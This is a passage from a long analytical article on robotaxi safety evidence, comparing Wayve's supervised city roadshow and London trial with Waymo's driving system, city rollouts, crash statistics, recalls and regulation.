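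In the 20 familiar cities, the gap between the models would measure how much local data had helped. That help would include knowledge of local customs as well as memory of streets, which is appropriate because the model would have neither in a new city. The 10 cities without data would serve as a check, since removing the data from the other 20 should make little difference there. A blind baseline is too dangerous to put on the road, but Wayve could run one on recordings from the same routes.

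The driving would not take long. Suppose the cars need one intervention every 20 km (an invented rate). Driving 100 km in each of the 20 familiar cities would then give about 100 interventions per model. If the two models were equally good and interventions arose independently, the ratio of their counts would fall between about 0.76 and 1.32 in 95% of tests. Interventions tend to cluster at difficult junctions, so the real range would be somewhat wider, but a twofold difference should still be clear. Both models together would cover 4,000 km in the familiar cities, which would take 160 hours at 25 km/h. The 10 cities without data would add 80 hours. The total is a small fraction of the roadshow's hours, so the main cost would be training the second model.

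## From supervised hours to driverless service

Even a test like that would keep an operator at the wheel of every car. It could measure how often Wayve's software needs help in an unfamiliar city, but a driverless taxi has nobody on board to give that help. Before Wayve can remove the operator, somebody has to estimate how often the car would have crashed without one, and the operator is there to prevent those crashes.

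### Two drivers, one safety record

When a supervised car gets through the day without a crash, the software and the operator share the credit. Suppose the software makes λ errors per mile that would cause a crash if nobody reacted, and the operator catches a share *c* of them. Leaving aside crashes that other road users cause, the fleet's record is:

crashes per mile = λ · (1 − c)

In an invented example, model A makes an error of this kind every 1,000 miles, and its operators catch 99.5% of them. Model B makes one every 10,000 miles, but its operators are less alert and catch 95%, so both fleets crash once every 200,000 miles. Without operators, a taxi covering 200 miles a day would crash every five days with model A and every 50 days with model B. Crash records from supervised driving would not show this tenfold difference, or how far both models are from being ready to drive alone.

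As the software improves and operators grow less alert, *c* can fall, so a fleet's crash rate may stay flat even in a year when the software gets much better.

### How far 10,000 hours go

Wayve reported more than 10,000 supervised hours for the first 90 cities of its roadshow, but not whether there were any crashes. Suppose there were none, and that the cars averaged 20 mph, which gives 200,000 miles. The calculation for a drive without interventions works for crashes too. At an average rate of *p* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is about e^(−*np*), which drops to 5% when *np* is very nearly 3. So, after *n* miles without a crash:

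95% upper limit on the crash rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200,000 miles without a crash, it gives an upper limit of one crash per 67,000 miles. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that American drivers have one crash per 535,000 miles. A tour without a crash would therefore be compatible with a crash rate eight times the American average.

That comparison is somewhat harsh on Wayve. The American figure probably counts only crashes reported to the police, since dividing some 3.2 trillion miles driven a year by about six million such crashes gives almost the same number. It also includes long stretches of motorway, where drivers crash less often per mile than in towns. Wayve drove half its hours in dense urban areas, so human drivers on the same routes would have crashed more often than once every 535,000 miles.

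The miles needed rise quickly for rarer events. In recent years the United States has had roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven.

| Event | American average | Miles needed without one | Time at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | One per 535,000 miles | 1.6 million | 80,000 hours |
| Death | About one per 80 million miles | 240 million | 12 million hours |

At the roadshow's early pace of about 111 hours a day, the crash figure would take two years and the death figure about 300.

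A developer with good software could also fail this test. A car with a fifth of the average driver's crash rate has a 55% chance of covering 1.6 million miles without a crash, and a car exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance. After one crash, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance needed rises to 2.5 million miles.

All these limits apply to the software and the operator together. If the operators caught 99% of dangerous errors, 200,000 miles without a crash would be compatible with software that made such an error every 670 miles.

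### What interventions add

Interventions happen far more often than crashes, so they provide evidence about safety sooner. A raw count mixes serious takeovers with trivial ones, but it becomes much more useful when reviewers check a sample to estimate how many were serious.

Suppose a fleet records 4,000 interventions in 200,000 miles, one every 50 miles. Reviewers pick 400 at random and conclude that 20 of them would have ended in a crash without the operator. That is 5%, so about 200 of the 4,000 interventions prevented a crash, or one every 1,000 miles. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure lies between roughly 650 and 1,600 miles. The crash count from the same drives could only put a limit on the crash rate of the software with an operator supervising it.

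The reliability of the estimate depends on how accurate the review is. If other drivers in the simulator swerved too readily, some crashes would look like near misses.

Reviewers should also count the times the car got stuck, as it did at the Detroit roadworks, because a stuck car with nobody inside could block the street.

### Wayve's absence from California's counts

California is the obvious place to look for Wayve's interventions. Since 2014 the state has made companies report each "disengagement", when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

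Wayve appears to file no such reports. It began testing in San Francisco in October 2024 but is not among the 30 permit holders that California DMV (2025) listed in March 2025, or the 26 that California DMV (2026) listed on 23 October 2026. This is probably because companies must report only tests at Level 3 and above. Sailo (2024), in *Wayve begins testing self-driving technology in San Francisco, US*, reported that the American programme would focus on driver assistance, which is Level 2.

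Nothing suggests that Wayve is breaking a rule. But the same mistake on the same street might or might not lead to a public report, depending on the level at which a company says it is testing.

The disengagement reports would have helped only a little anyway. Nuro, a Californian developer, had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Its distance per disengagement fell from about 2,040 miles to 650. The group took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Uber, Lucid and Nuro were planning. It may be one, but the distance could also have fallen because Nuro moved to harder streets or told operators to take over sooner. By November 2026 the DMV had listed Nuro's Lucid cars among the vehicles that companies may test without a safety driver.

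The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports also exclude driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to move beyond testing, so they omit much of the driving by the most advanced services.

California plans to replace disengagements with measures that depend less on a safety driver's judgement. Under the California DMV's proposal, companies would report crashes, total mileage, traffic violations, certain system failures and cases where a driverless car stopped and couldn't continue. They would also report hard braking during tests, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. The braking rule would apply only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, which would exclude many of the narrow streets where Wayve likes to show its software.

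### What passengers saw

Dickmann's account of his ride around Leonberg in December 2025 remains the most detailed by an engineer. The ride was on a Monday morning, with patches of ice on the ground, delivery vans stopping unpredictably and parents taking children to school. Dickmann found the steering fluid, with none of the late corrections that often indicate poor planning. In a residential area with children on bicycles, the car adjusted its speed to the visibility and not just the posted limit. On the motorway it kept a longer gap than an assertive driver would, which he thought sensible for a car without rear radar.

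The car also impressed him at a zebra crossing on a multi-lane road, where a family was stepping out from the right. It began to slow before the crossing was fully in view. But it matched the braking of a vehicle ahead, so the software may have been following that vehicle rather than reacting to the family. A passenger can't easily tell the difference, which matters when there is no vehicle ahead to follow.

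Dickmann had reservations about the sparse radar and the lack of rain, snow or low sun. He had no time to go into how Wayve validates its software. He expects end-to-end systems to have the most difficulty with safety cases and European approval, because their decisions are hard to explain. He knows the subject well, but he was not neutral. A Wayve vice president he already knew had invited him, and his article calls the company Europe's "last chance" in automated driving.

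In London, Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* describes a trip of nearly an hour in which the safety driver touched neither the wheel nor the pedals. At 10 mph, a reasonable guess for London traffic, that is about ten miles. By the rule of three, ten miles without an intervention is compatible with a rate of one every three miles or so. The writer is right that a robotaxi "can easily be imagined" from such a ride, but running one requires much more evidence.

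Other rides were less smooth. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), the car braked hard once on a three-mile loop in north London, at a changing traffic light. *London's driverless revolution* describes a ride in which the car overtook a bus, leaving enough room for an oncoming cyclist, and then accelerated over a zebra crossing while pedestrians were "dithering" beside the crossing.

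The journalist admired the car's decisiveness at the crossing, but Britain's Highway Code says drivers should give way to people waiting to cross and must give way once someone has stepped onto the crossing. A recording would show whether the pedestrians were waiting or only chatting on the pavement. If they were only chatting, the car did the right thing. If they were waiting, it made a mistake that no intervention count would include, because the operator did not intervene.

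Like Leonberg, north London is also home ground for Wayve, so rides there are a poor guide to the other 500 cities.

### Uber's cars in London

On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering trips in London in cars that run Wayve's software, with no invitation needed. Passengers can go anywhere in the city except the airports, according to Wayve (2026). Anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may get one of the cars at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before pickup. A screen inside shows the car's planned path.

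The cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Uber owns and runs them, as The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* explains. Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 for a one-year trial. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) puts the number at launch at 15, but Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, counted 12 on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

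Demand far exceeds the trial's capacity. Before the launch, more than 140,000 Londoners had chosen a setting in the app that raises their chances of getting a Wayve car, according to company figures reported by Nordqvist. If 15 cars each made 20 trips a day, they would need over 15 months to give each of those people one ride.

As a test of Wayve's software, the service has one great advantage over the roadshow because passengers decide where the car goes. Wayve can't avoid a junction that the software handles badly if a customer lives next to it. But Uber still decides which requests to offer the cars, so it could favour easier trips.

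The crash record alone won't be very informative. If all 15 cars drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 550,000 miles in a year. Human drivers, at the American average, would have about one crash over that distance, so neither zero crashes nor two would be unusual. A count of interventions, sorted by cause, would be far more useful. TfL kept the power to monitor the trial, so it may be able to get this count even if the public never sees it.

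The drivers' habits would affect any such count. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the journalist Olivia Solon, who rode in one of the cars for Bloomberg, described the driver's hands as hovering over the wheel. On another trip, past Westminster, the driver kept his hands in his lap, according to *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026).

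Most of the detailed accounts date from the week of the launch, before the service had a record to examine. Judging any later incident will require knowing whether a human or the software was driving. In April 2026 a Waymo test car broke through police tape at a crime scene in Harlesden, north-west London, and narrowly missed a police car. A human was driving at the time, according to OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Without that detail, the incident would look like a serious software failure. A fleet operator can also make the opposite mistake by blaming the driver for a crash in which the software handed over too late.

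### Why a driver is still there

TfL licensed the Uber cars as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa therefore calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical".

That description of the licence is right, but it doesn't explain why Uber and Wayve chose that licence. Britain had opened a separate route for driverless services on 15 May, nearly four months before the launch. By early September, no operator had completed even its first stage in London.

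The delay could be due to the regulatory process, the software or both. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was holding companies up by not producing the guidelines they needed. Kersley spoke to people at TfL and the companies and found that disputes inside TfL and City Hall had contributed to the delay, as had "the limits of cutting-edge technology". Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, did not give The Next Web a date for removing the drivers.

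Wayve does not appear to have driven on a public road anywhere without a person ready to take over. In Britain, the older code of practice for trials requires a safety driver at all times, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Wayve is not on the California DMV's list of companies that may test without a driver. The cars in Leonberg drive at Level 2+.

Tokyo will begin much as London does. Uber, Wayve and Nissan signed a memorandum in March 2026 for a pilot using Nissan Leaf cars with a safety operator on board, as The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo* reports. In August, Uber's Japanese arm and the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu still planned to launch in late 2026, according to OECD's *Uber and Hinomaru Kotsu Partner for Tokyo Robotaxi Pilot Using AI Technology* (2026). The pilot depends on approval from Japanese regulators.

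### Permission to drive without one

A driverless taxi service generally needs approval for the vehicle and separate permission to carry passengers in a particular place.

| Place | Approval of the vehicle or system | Permission for the service |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Vehicle Certification Agency | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, with TfL's consent for taxi-like services in London |
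| European Union | A national authority, under an EU regulation of 2022 | Each member state sets its own rules; in Germany, the authority of the federal state approves the operating area |
| Japan | Transport ministry | The public safety commission of the prefecture, under a law in force since April 2023 |
| California | DMV permit, after the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | DMV sets places and conditions, and the state's utilities commission permits passenger services |

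In Britain, the permit for carrying passengers covers accessibility, passenger protection and the handling of incidents, among other things. According to the London Assembly, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency can suspend, change or withdraw it. TfL can block the permit by refusing consent, though it does not issue it.

TfL could refuse to consent to driverless service. In August 2026 Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, said the committee still had "many questions about the safeguarding of passengers". She did not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation at that stage (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). The committee scrutinises TfL but doesn't make the decision. Many Londoners share its doubts. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 adults in London in June 2026, 42% opposed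 autonomous passenger vehicles and 29% supported them.

Observers disagree about which approval will be harder to get. Wright, in *How will 'robotaxis' work in London?*, thinks that companies should have little difficulty showing government agencies that their vehicles are safe, and that TfL will have the final say. Dickmann expects vehicle approval to be the hard part for a system like Wayve's. Wright's view fits a company like Waymo, which can point to its driverless record in American cities. Wayve has no such record, so Dickmann's worry applies more strongly to it.

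The safety standard will also become more explicit when the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act comes into force, which the government plans for the second half of 2027. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones.

#### Why a general model needs local permission

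In California, a company with a permit to test with a safety driver may do so on any public road, but for driverless tests the DMV specifies the places, hours, weather and speeds. The developer WeRide may test driverless cars in San Jose and Santa Clara by day, at up to 50 mph. AutoMo may drive around the clock in parts of San Francisco, but only from 9 am to 9 pm in Sunnyvale. To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which lists them in *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*.

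The reasons for these limits still apply to a model that needs no local training, because risky encounters are more common in some cities than in others. Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco. The operator also needs local arrangements, such as staff who can reach a stranded car and a way for the fire brigade to move one.

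Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group, argues that "no one should simply arrive in London and deploy autonomous technology". In the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), he welcomes the supervised service as a step in a gradual process. His group works with Wayve on simulation.

A good argument on the other side is that no company could prove its safety from scratch in every city. A car must drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show, by the rule of three, that it matches the average American crash rate. Repeating this in 506 cities would take more than 800 million miles. Regulators will have to accept some evidence from elsewhere, and that is easier to justify for a single model than for 506 locally tuned ones.

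How much they should accept depends on whether the model makes dangerous errors at a similar rate across cities. The roadshow was well suited to measuring this, at least roughly. If Wayve published the number of serious interventions and the distance driven in each city, a regulator in Manchester could see whether results from Leeds and Hamburg were a reasonable guide.

#### Where carmakers come in

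Driver assistance avoids much of this. Approval of a car model usually covers a whole market, and the human driver stays responsible in every town, so a carmaker doesn't need TfL's consent to sell the software in London.

Wayve's agreements with carmakers are mainly for supervised software. Nissan's covers Level 2+, although Autocar reports that the car will carry a lidar unit so that Nissan can later offer Level 3 on motorways. The Mercedes-Benz agreement is also for consumer cars, for which Wayve has so far announced supervised software from 2027. Stellantis has agreed to Level 2++ for its consumer cars and has a separate plan with Wayve and Uber for Level 4 robotaxis.

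The orders are a sign that experienced engineers think the software can become a product. However, all three carmakers also invested in the funding round Wayve announced in February 2026, so they have a financial interest in its success.

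## How Waymo drives and how it enters a new city

In October 2026, Waymo's cars were carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Wayve has not yet done this. Neural networks now do most of the driving in Waymo's cars, with the map as one of their inputs, though people often still picture the cars as robots that follow hand-written rules along a stored map.

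Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from Waymo's own blog, and the company had its own interests in publishing the posts. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, links a technical post from December 2025 to incidents in which Waymo cars killed pets. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends also suit a company with Waymo's head start. Even so, the posts give more detail about Waymo's current system than Wayve has given about the AI Driver.

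### The sensors and the map

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what each type of sensor does. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust.

When Waymo presented its sixth-generation equipment in 2024, it listed 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidar units. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the Ojai, the first vehicle with the new equipment, had begun taking public riders by July. The Ojai still carries far more sensors than the cars that journalists rode in during Wayve's roadshow.

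Waymo calls its HD map a "prior". The map gives the onboard computer the fixed features in advance, so it can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map also helps in poor visibility, and Waymo uses it to speed up validation before it launches in a city. AI software keeps the maps up to date, so mapping is no longer purely manual.

### How the car chooses a path

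In its early years Waymo had a separate model for each job, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. It has since merged them into a few large ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main one, the Waymo Foundation Model, in three parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It puts out a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are sets of numbers much like the internal representation in Wayve's research models.
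- The driving VLM, or vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear, the VLM can signal that the car should turn round anyway. It is too slow to control the car from moment to moment.
- The world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, produces map data and proposes paths for the car.

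Waymo also trains its model end to end, so corrections pass back through the whole network. If a proposed path runs too close to a cyclist, training can adjust the layers that located the cyclist as well as those that chose the path. Unlike a pure end-to-end model, Waymo's must also output objects, lanes and other results that a second program can read.

The foundation model is too large for a car, so Waymo adapts it into a "teacher" that drives well and distils the teacher into a smaller "student", much as Wayve does. The student has the same structure as the foundation model, which suggests that the car also carries a small version of the VLM.

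A separate validation layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it and blocks any that exceeds physical limits, breaks traffic laws or risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based", so it too is more than a list of written rules.

Such a check adds less safety if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous path every 10,000 miles, and the check stops 99% of them (both figures are invented). If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once every million miles. If the check misses a tenth of the dangerous paths because both systems failed to detect the same pedestrian, and stops 99% of the rest, one gets through about every 92,000 miles. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its 2025 post lists signals for validating paths among the foundation model's outputs. The layer may also use other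 information, but Waymo doesn't appear to have published how often it blocks a path or misses a dangerous one.

### How the software improves

Waymo also builds a simulator and a "critic" from the foundation model. The critic searches recordings of real and simulated drives for poor driving, such as a clumsy merge. Waymo then generates a better response to the same situation, adds it to the training data and tests the new version of the driving model on that scene in simulation. If the critic no longer finds the fault and the new version passes a safety review, Waymo releases it to the fleet. Waymo also trains the driving model in the simulator using reinforcement learning.

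Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more miles recorded by its driverless cars. This eases the problem that Ross and Bagnell described, because the driverless recordings include the situations that the software's own driving leads to. Waymo writes that without a good critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework", but the critic and the driver come from the same model, so the critic may overlook the same things the driver does.

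The Waymo World Model of February 2026 generates simulated scenes for engineers and does not drive the cars. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied video collection, mostly of things other than Waymo's driving. It can therefore generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, with matching lidar data. It can also turn ordinary dash-cam footage into a simulation. However, the rarer the scene, the harder it is to check the generated lidar data against real data.

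### Research on end-to-end driving

In October 2024 Waymo's researchers published EMMA, which is close to the pure end-to-end design that the company now argues against. EMMA is a version of Gemini that takes in camera images, along with a route command and the car's recent positions written as text, and outputs the car's next positions, also as text. It can detect objects and trace the road layout in the same way. Its planning improved by 6.7% when it described the scene and the important objects first.

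EMMA could handle only a few images at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo presented it as research, not a product. The driving VLM may build on EMMA, since both adapt Gemini to driving, but the VLM only supplies input to a system that has other sensors and a separate check.

Waymo's work on prediction also borrows from language models. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes MotionLM, a network that treats each small movement of a vehicle as a word and predicts the next words for several vehicles together. Performance improved with larger models, more data and more computing power per prediction.

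*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 clips of rare situations, most 20 seconds long, for testing end-to-end models on hard cases. The clips come from 6.4 million miles of driving. Rules and an AI model picked out 6,888 miles that looked unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The situations include construction zones, animals and furniture on the road, and vehicles cutting in. Some cities appear only in the test set, a precaution that many benchmarks don't take.

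Xu and colleagues also replaced the usual scoring. The NAVSIM score drops to zero if a car leaves the drivable surface, but swerving partly off the road may be the right way to avoid a falling scooter. It is also hard to calculate the time to collision with a flock of birds. In WOD-E2E, experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment, and a model scores well if its plan is close to a highly rated one. This is still an open-loop test, and it gives models only camera images, so we can learn little from the results about Waymo's cars.

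| Part | Where Waymo uses it |
|---|---|
| HD map, student driving model, validation layer | In the cars |
| Driving VLM | In training, and probably in the cars in a smaller form |
| Foundation model and teachers | In data centres, to train the smaller models |
| Simulator, critic, Waymo World Model | In data centres, for training and testing |
| EMMA, MotionLM, WOD-E2E | Published research |

### Opening a city, step by step

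Waymo's route into a new city has five stages:

1. Staff drive the cars by hand to map the streets.
2. The software drives with a specialist at the wheel.
3. Waymo decides whether the software is ready to drive there alone. Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses, but the company applies them itself.
4. Employees ride with nobody at the wheel.
5. Members of the public ride, usually people from a waiting list first and then anyone with the app.

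In August 2026, Waymo was at the beginning of this process in Munich. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that Waymo would start mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel within weeks. Wayve's roadshow corresponds to the second stage. Its real achievement is skipping the first stage, mapping, but it never tried the fourth.

Waymo named Austin as a future city in August 2023 and opened its service there, through Uber's app, in March 2025. That took about 19 months. Later cities went faster:

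| City | Waymo names it | Employees ride without a specialist | First public riders | Anyone can ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | July 2025 | Late 2025 | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Denver | September 2025 | After 8 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Not in the October opening |
| San Diego | November 2025 | After 8 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Tampa | November 2025 | After 8 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

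The last stages have become shorter. Waymo took more than five months in Dallas, and about six in Houston, to go from its first public riders to opening the service to everyone. It took six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, going by the dates in Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The employees-only stage lasted less than eight weeks in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, compared with about three months in Dallas.

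It's less clear that the whole process is still speeding up. Dallas took about seven months from announcement to first public ride, while the three later cities took between nine and twelve. Counting from the announcement can also leave out earlier testing. Waymo sent test cars to San Diego early in 2025, more than a year and a half before the first public ride there. Permits can hold up a launch too. California's utilities commission approved the San Diego service only in mid-August 2026, a few weeks before it opened.

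Foreign cities take longer. Drivers began mapping Tokyo for Waymo in April 2025, and 18 months later Waymo still had no public service there. Like Wayve, Waymo seems to expand fastest into places similar to those where it already drives.

The number of cities Waymo serves, like Wayve's 506, is a poor guide to how much of each city the cars cover. In September 2026 the Nashville service covered 50 square miles, about a tenth of the city's area. In a single week in October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Nashville, Los Angeles, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

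### The service in late 2026

In February 2026 Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and planned to expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, according to Hong. By the end of October it had reached 15 cities in total, so it was well behind if the plan meant public service in each new city. Its fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles, and it aimed to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

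The best recent figures come from California, where companies must report to the utilities commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there between July and September. Waymo had passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of June, so its total must now be above 300 million.

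Waymo's driverless cars have nobody in the driver's seat, but they still need help from people. In those three months, Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles. This rate isn't comparable with the rate of interventions on a supervised drive, because an operator at the wheel can prevent a crash in half a second, whereas a remote helper mostly responds to requests from a car that has already slowed or stopped.

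Waymo is still testing in London. It announced in October 2025 that it would offer driverless rides there in 2026, and its test cars were on the streets by the spring. At the end of October 2026, however, it served only American cities. Waymo still names London and Munich as its first European deployments and has signed up Allianz Partners to handle insurance and claims. In London it needs the same permits and consent from TfL as Wayve and Uber.

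### The safety record

In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to that January. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, took the crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. Waymo supplied the mileage. For each kind of crash they calculated:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human benchmark)

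The benchmark is the difficult part. The team used police records of human crashes in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used. Busy districts have more crashes, so the benchmark also has to reflect where Waymo drives:

benchmark = Σ_g (m_g / M) · h_g

Here *m_g* is Waymo's mileage in district *g*, *M* is its total mileage, and *h_g* is the human crash rate in that district. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown while people do a quarter of theirs there. The benchmark is then five crashes per million miles, while the overall human rate is three. A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look a fifth better than the benchmark but a third worse than the overall human rate.

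Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the benchmark, with a 95% range from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that estimate is based on very few cases.

Waymo's newest safety figures cover 270 million miles through the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The reduction in injury crashes is 93% for those involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The company's headline claim, that at least 841 people avoided injury, is an estimate. It implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance and that Waymo had about 185, or one every 1.5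 million miles.

#### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark corrects for the many minor injuries that police never hear about, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. A critic could say this makes Waymo look better, since Waymo must report its own crashes, but without the correction the 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury comparison. Hubbard finds that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California last summer had no rider aboard. Hitting a wall can put a human driver in hospital, but it injures nobody if the car is empty. Part of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in the cars. Airbag deployments depend much less on how many people are aboard, and in the 2025 study the rate of junction crashes in which an airbag went off was still 91% lower.

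The human average also includes old cars. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re allowed for this by comparing insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for new vehicles that had driver assistance. Waymo still had about 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Nobody has made an equally good comparison with the careful and competent drivers that British law will use as its standard.

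There are still too few deaths to judge Waymo's fatality rate. At the American average, 300 million miles of driving would result in about four deaths. Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The rule of three therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes no events. With so few deaths, the cause of each matters more than the total.

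None of these objections overturns the finding that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places studied. But the newest figures cover only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where the company has the most experience, so they don't show how safe the cars are in their first winter in Denver.

### Recalls and failures

Crash rates also miss mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus, where the law requires traffic to wait for children to cross. The school district in Austin reported at least 19 similar cases that term. In December Waymo issued a recall for just over 3,000 cars, which it carried out as a software update. The district reported further cases after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation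 Safety Board began its own investigation. Waymo had by then been carrying the public in Austin for months.

An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains. In 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months and returned them at the end of July. Reported collisions in California have since fallen. Hubbard gives 201 for July to September, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 in the previous quarter. These counts include even the slightest contact.

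Waymo's most visible failure came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead light as a four-way stop, but some cars first sent remote staff a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that staff answered late, and cars stood still in junctions until the company suspended the service. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without trouble. Because hundreds of cars relied on the same software and the same remote staff, one weakness blocked streets all over the city.

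## What maps and written rules add, and what they cost

The Waymo cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco had an HD map and a rule for dark traffic lights, so maps and rules don't prevent every problem. Yet in the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Waymo said that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Siddartha Khastgir, whose group at Warwick works with Wayve, told the same reporter that end-to-end models should be quicker to develop and sell, but he wouldn't call either technology safer.

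### What a map adds to the sensors

Satellite positioning can be off by several metres among tall buildings, which is enough to place a car in the wrong lane. A car with an HD map corrects the error by matching nearby walls and kerbs to those on the map. Wayve's car relies less on an exact position because it steers by the lane edges and vehicles its sensors detect. Snow can hide those edges, but a map still shows where they are. Even then, the map isn't always the better guide, because other drivers will be following tyre tracks that may not match the lanes.

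The survey also covers what lies round the next bend. Suppose a bend hides a stop line until the car is 25 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its stopping distance in metres at a speed of *v* metres per second is:

d = 0.5 · v + v² / 8

At 50 km/h this comes to 31 metres, so a car without a map would overshoot the line unless it had already slowed to about 44 km/h. A car with a map can start braking before the line comes into view. But the map doesn't show a broken-down lorry just past the bend, so to be safe the car has to slow to 44 km/h with or without a map, and the map mostly makes the drive smoother. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's model has learned this kind of caution from training, creeping forward at a blind turn until it can see and slowing down in fog.

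A map is most valuable as a second opinion when the sensors are working badly. Say it shows a stop sign that the cameras haven't detected. Either someone has removed the sign since the survey or the cameras have missed it. If *m* is the chance that the map is still right and *s* is the chance that the cameras miss a sign that is there, then:

P(sign is there | not detected) = m · s / (m · s + 1 − m)

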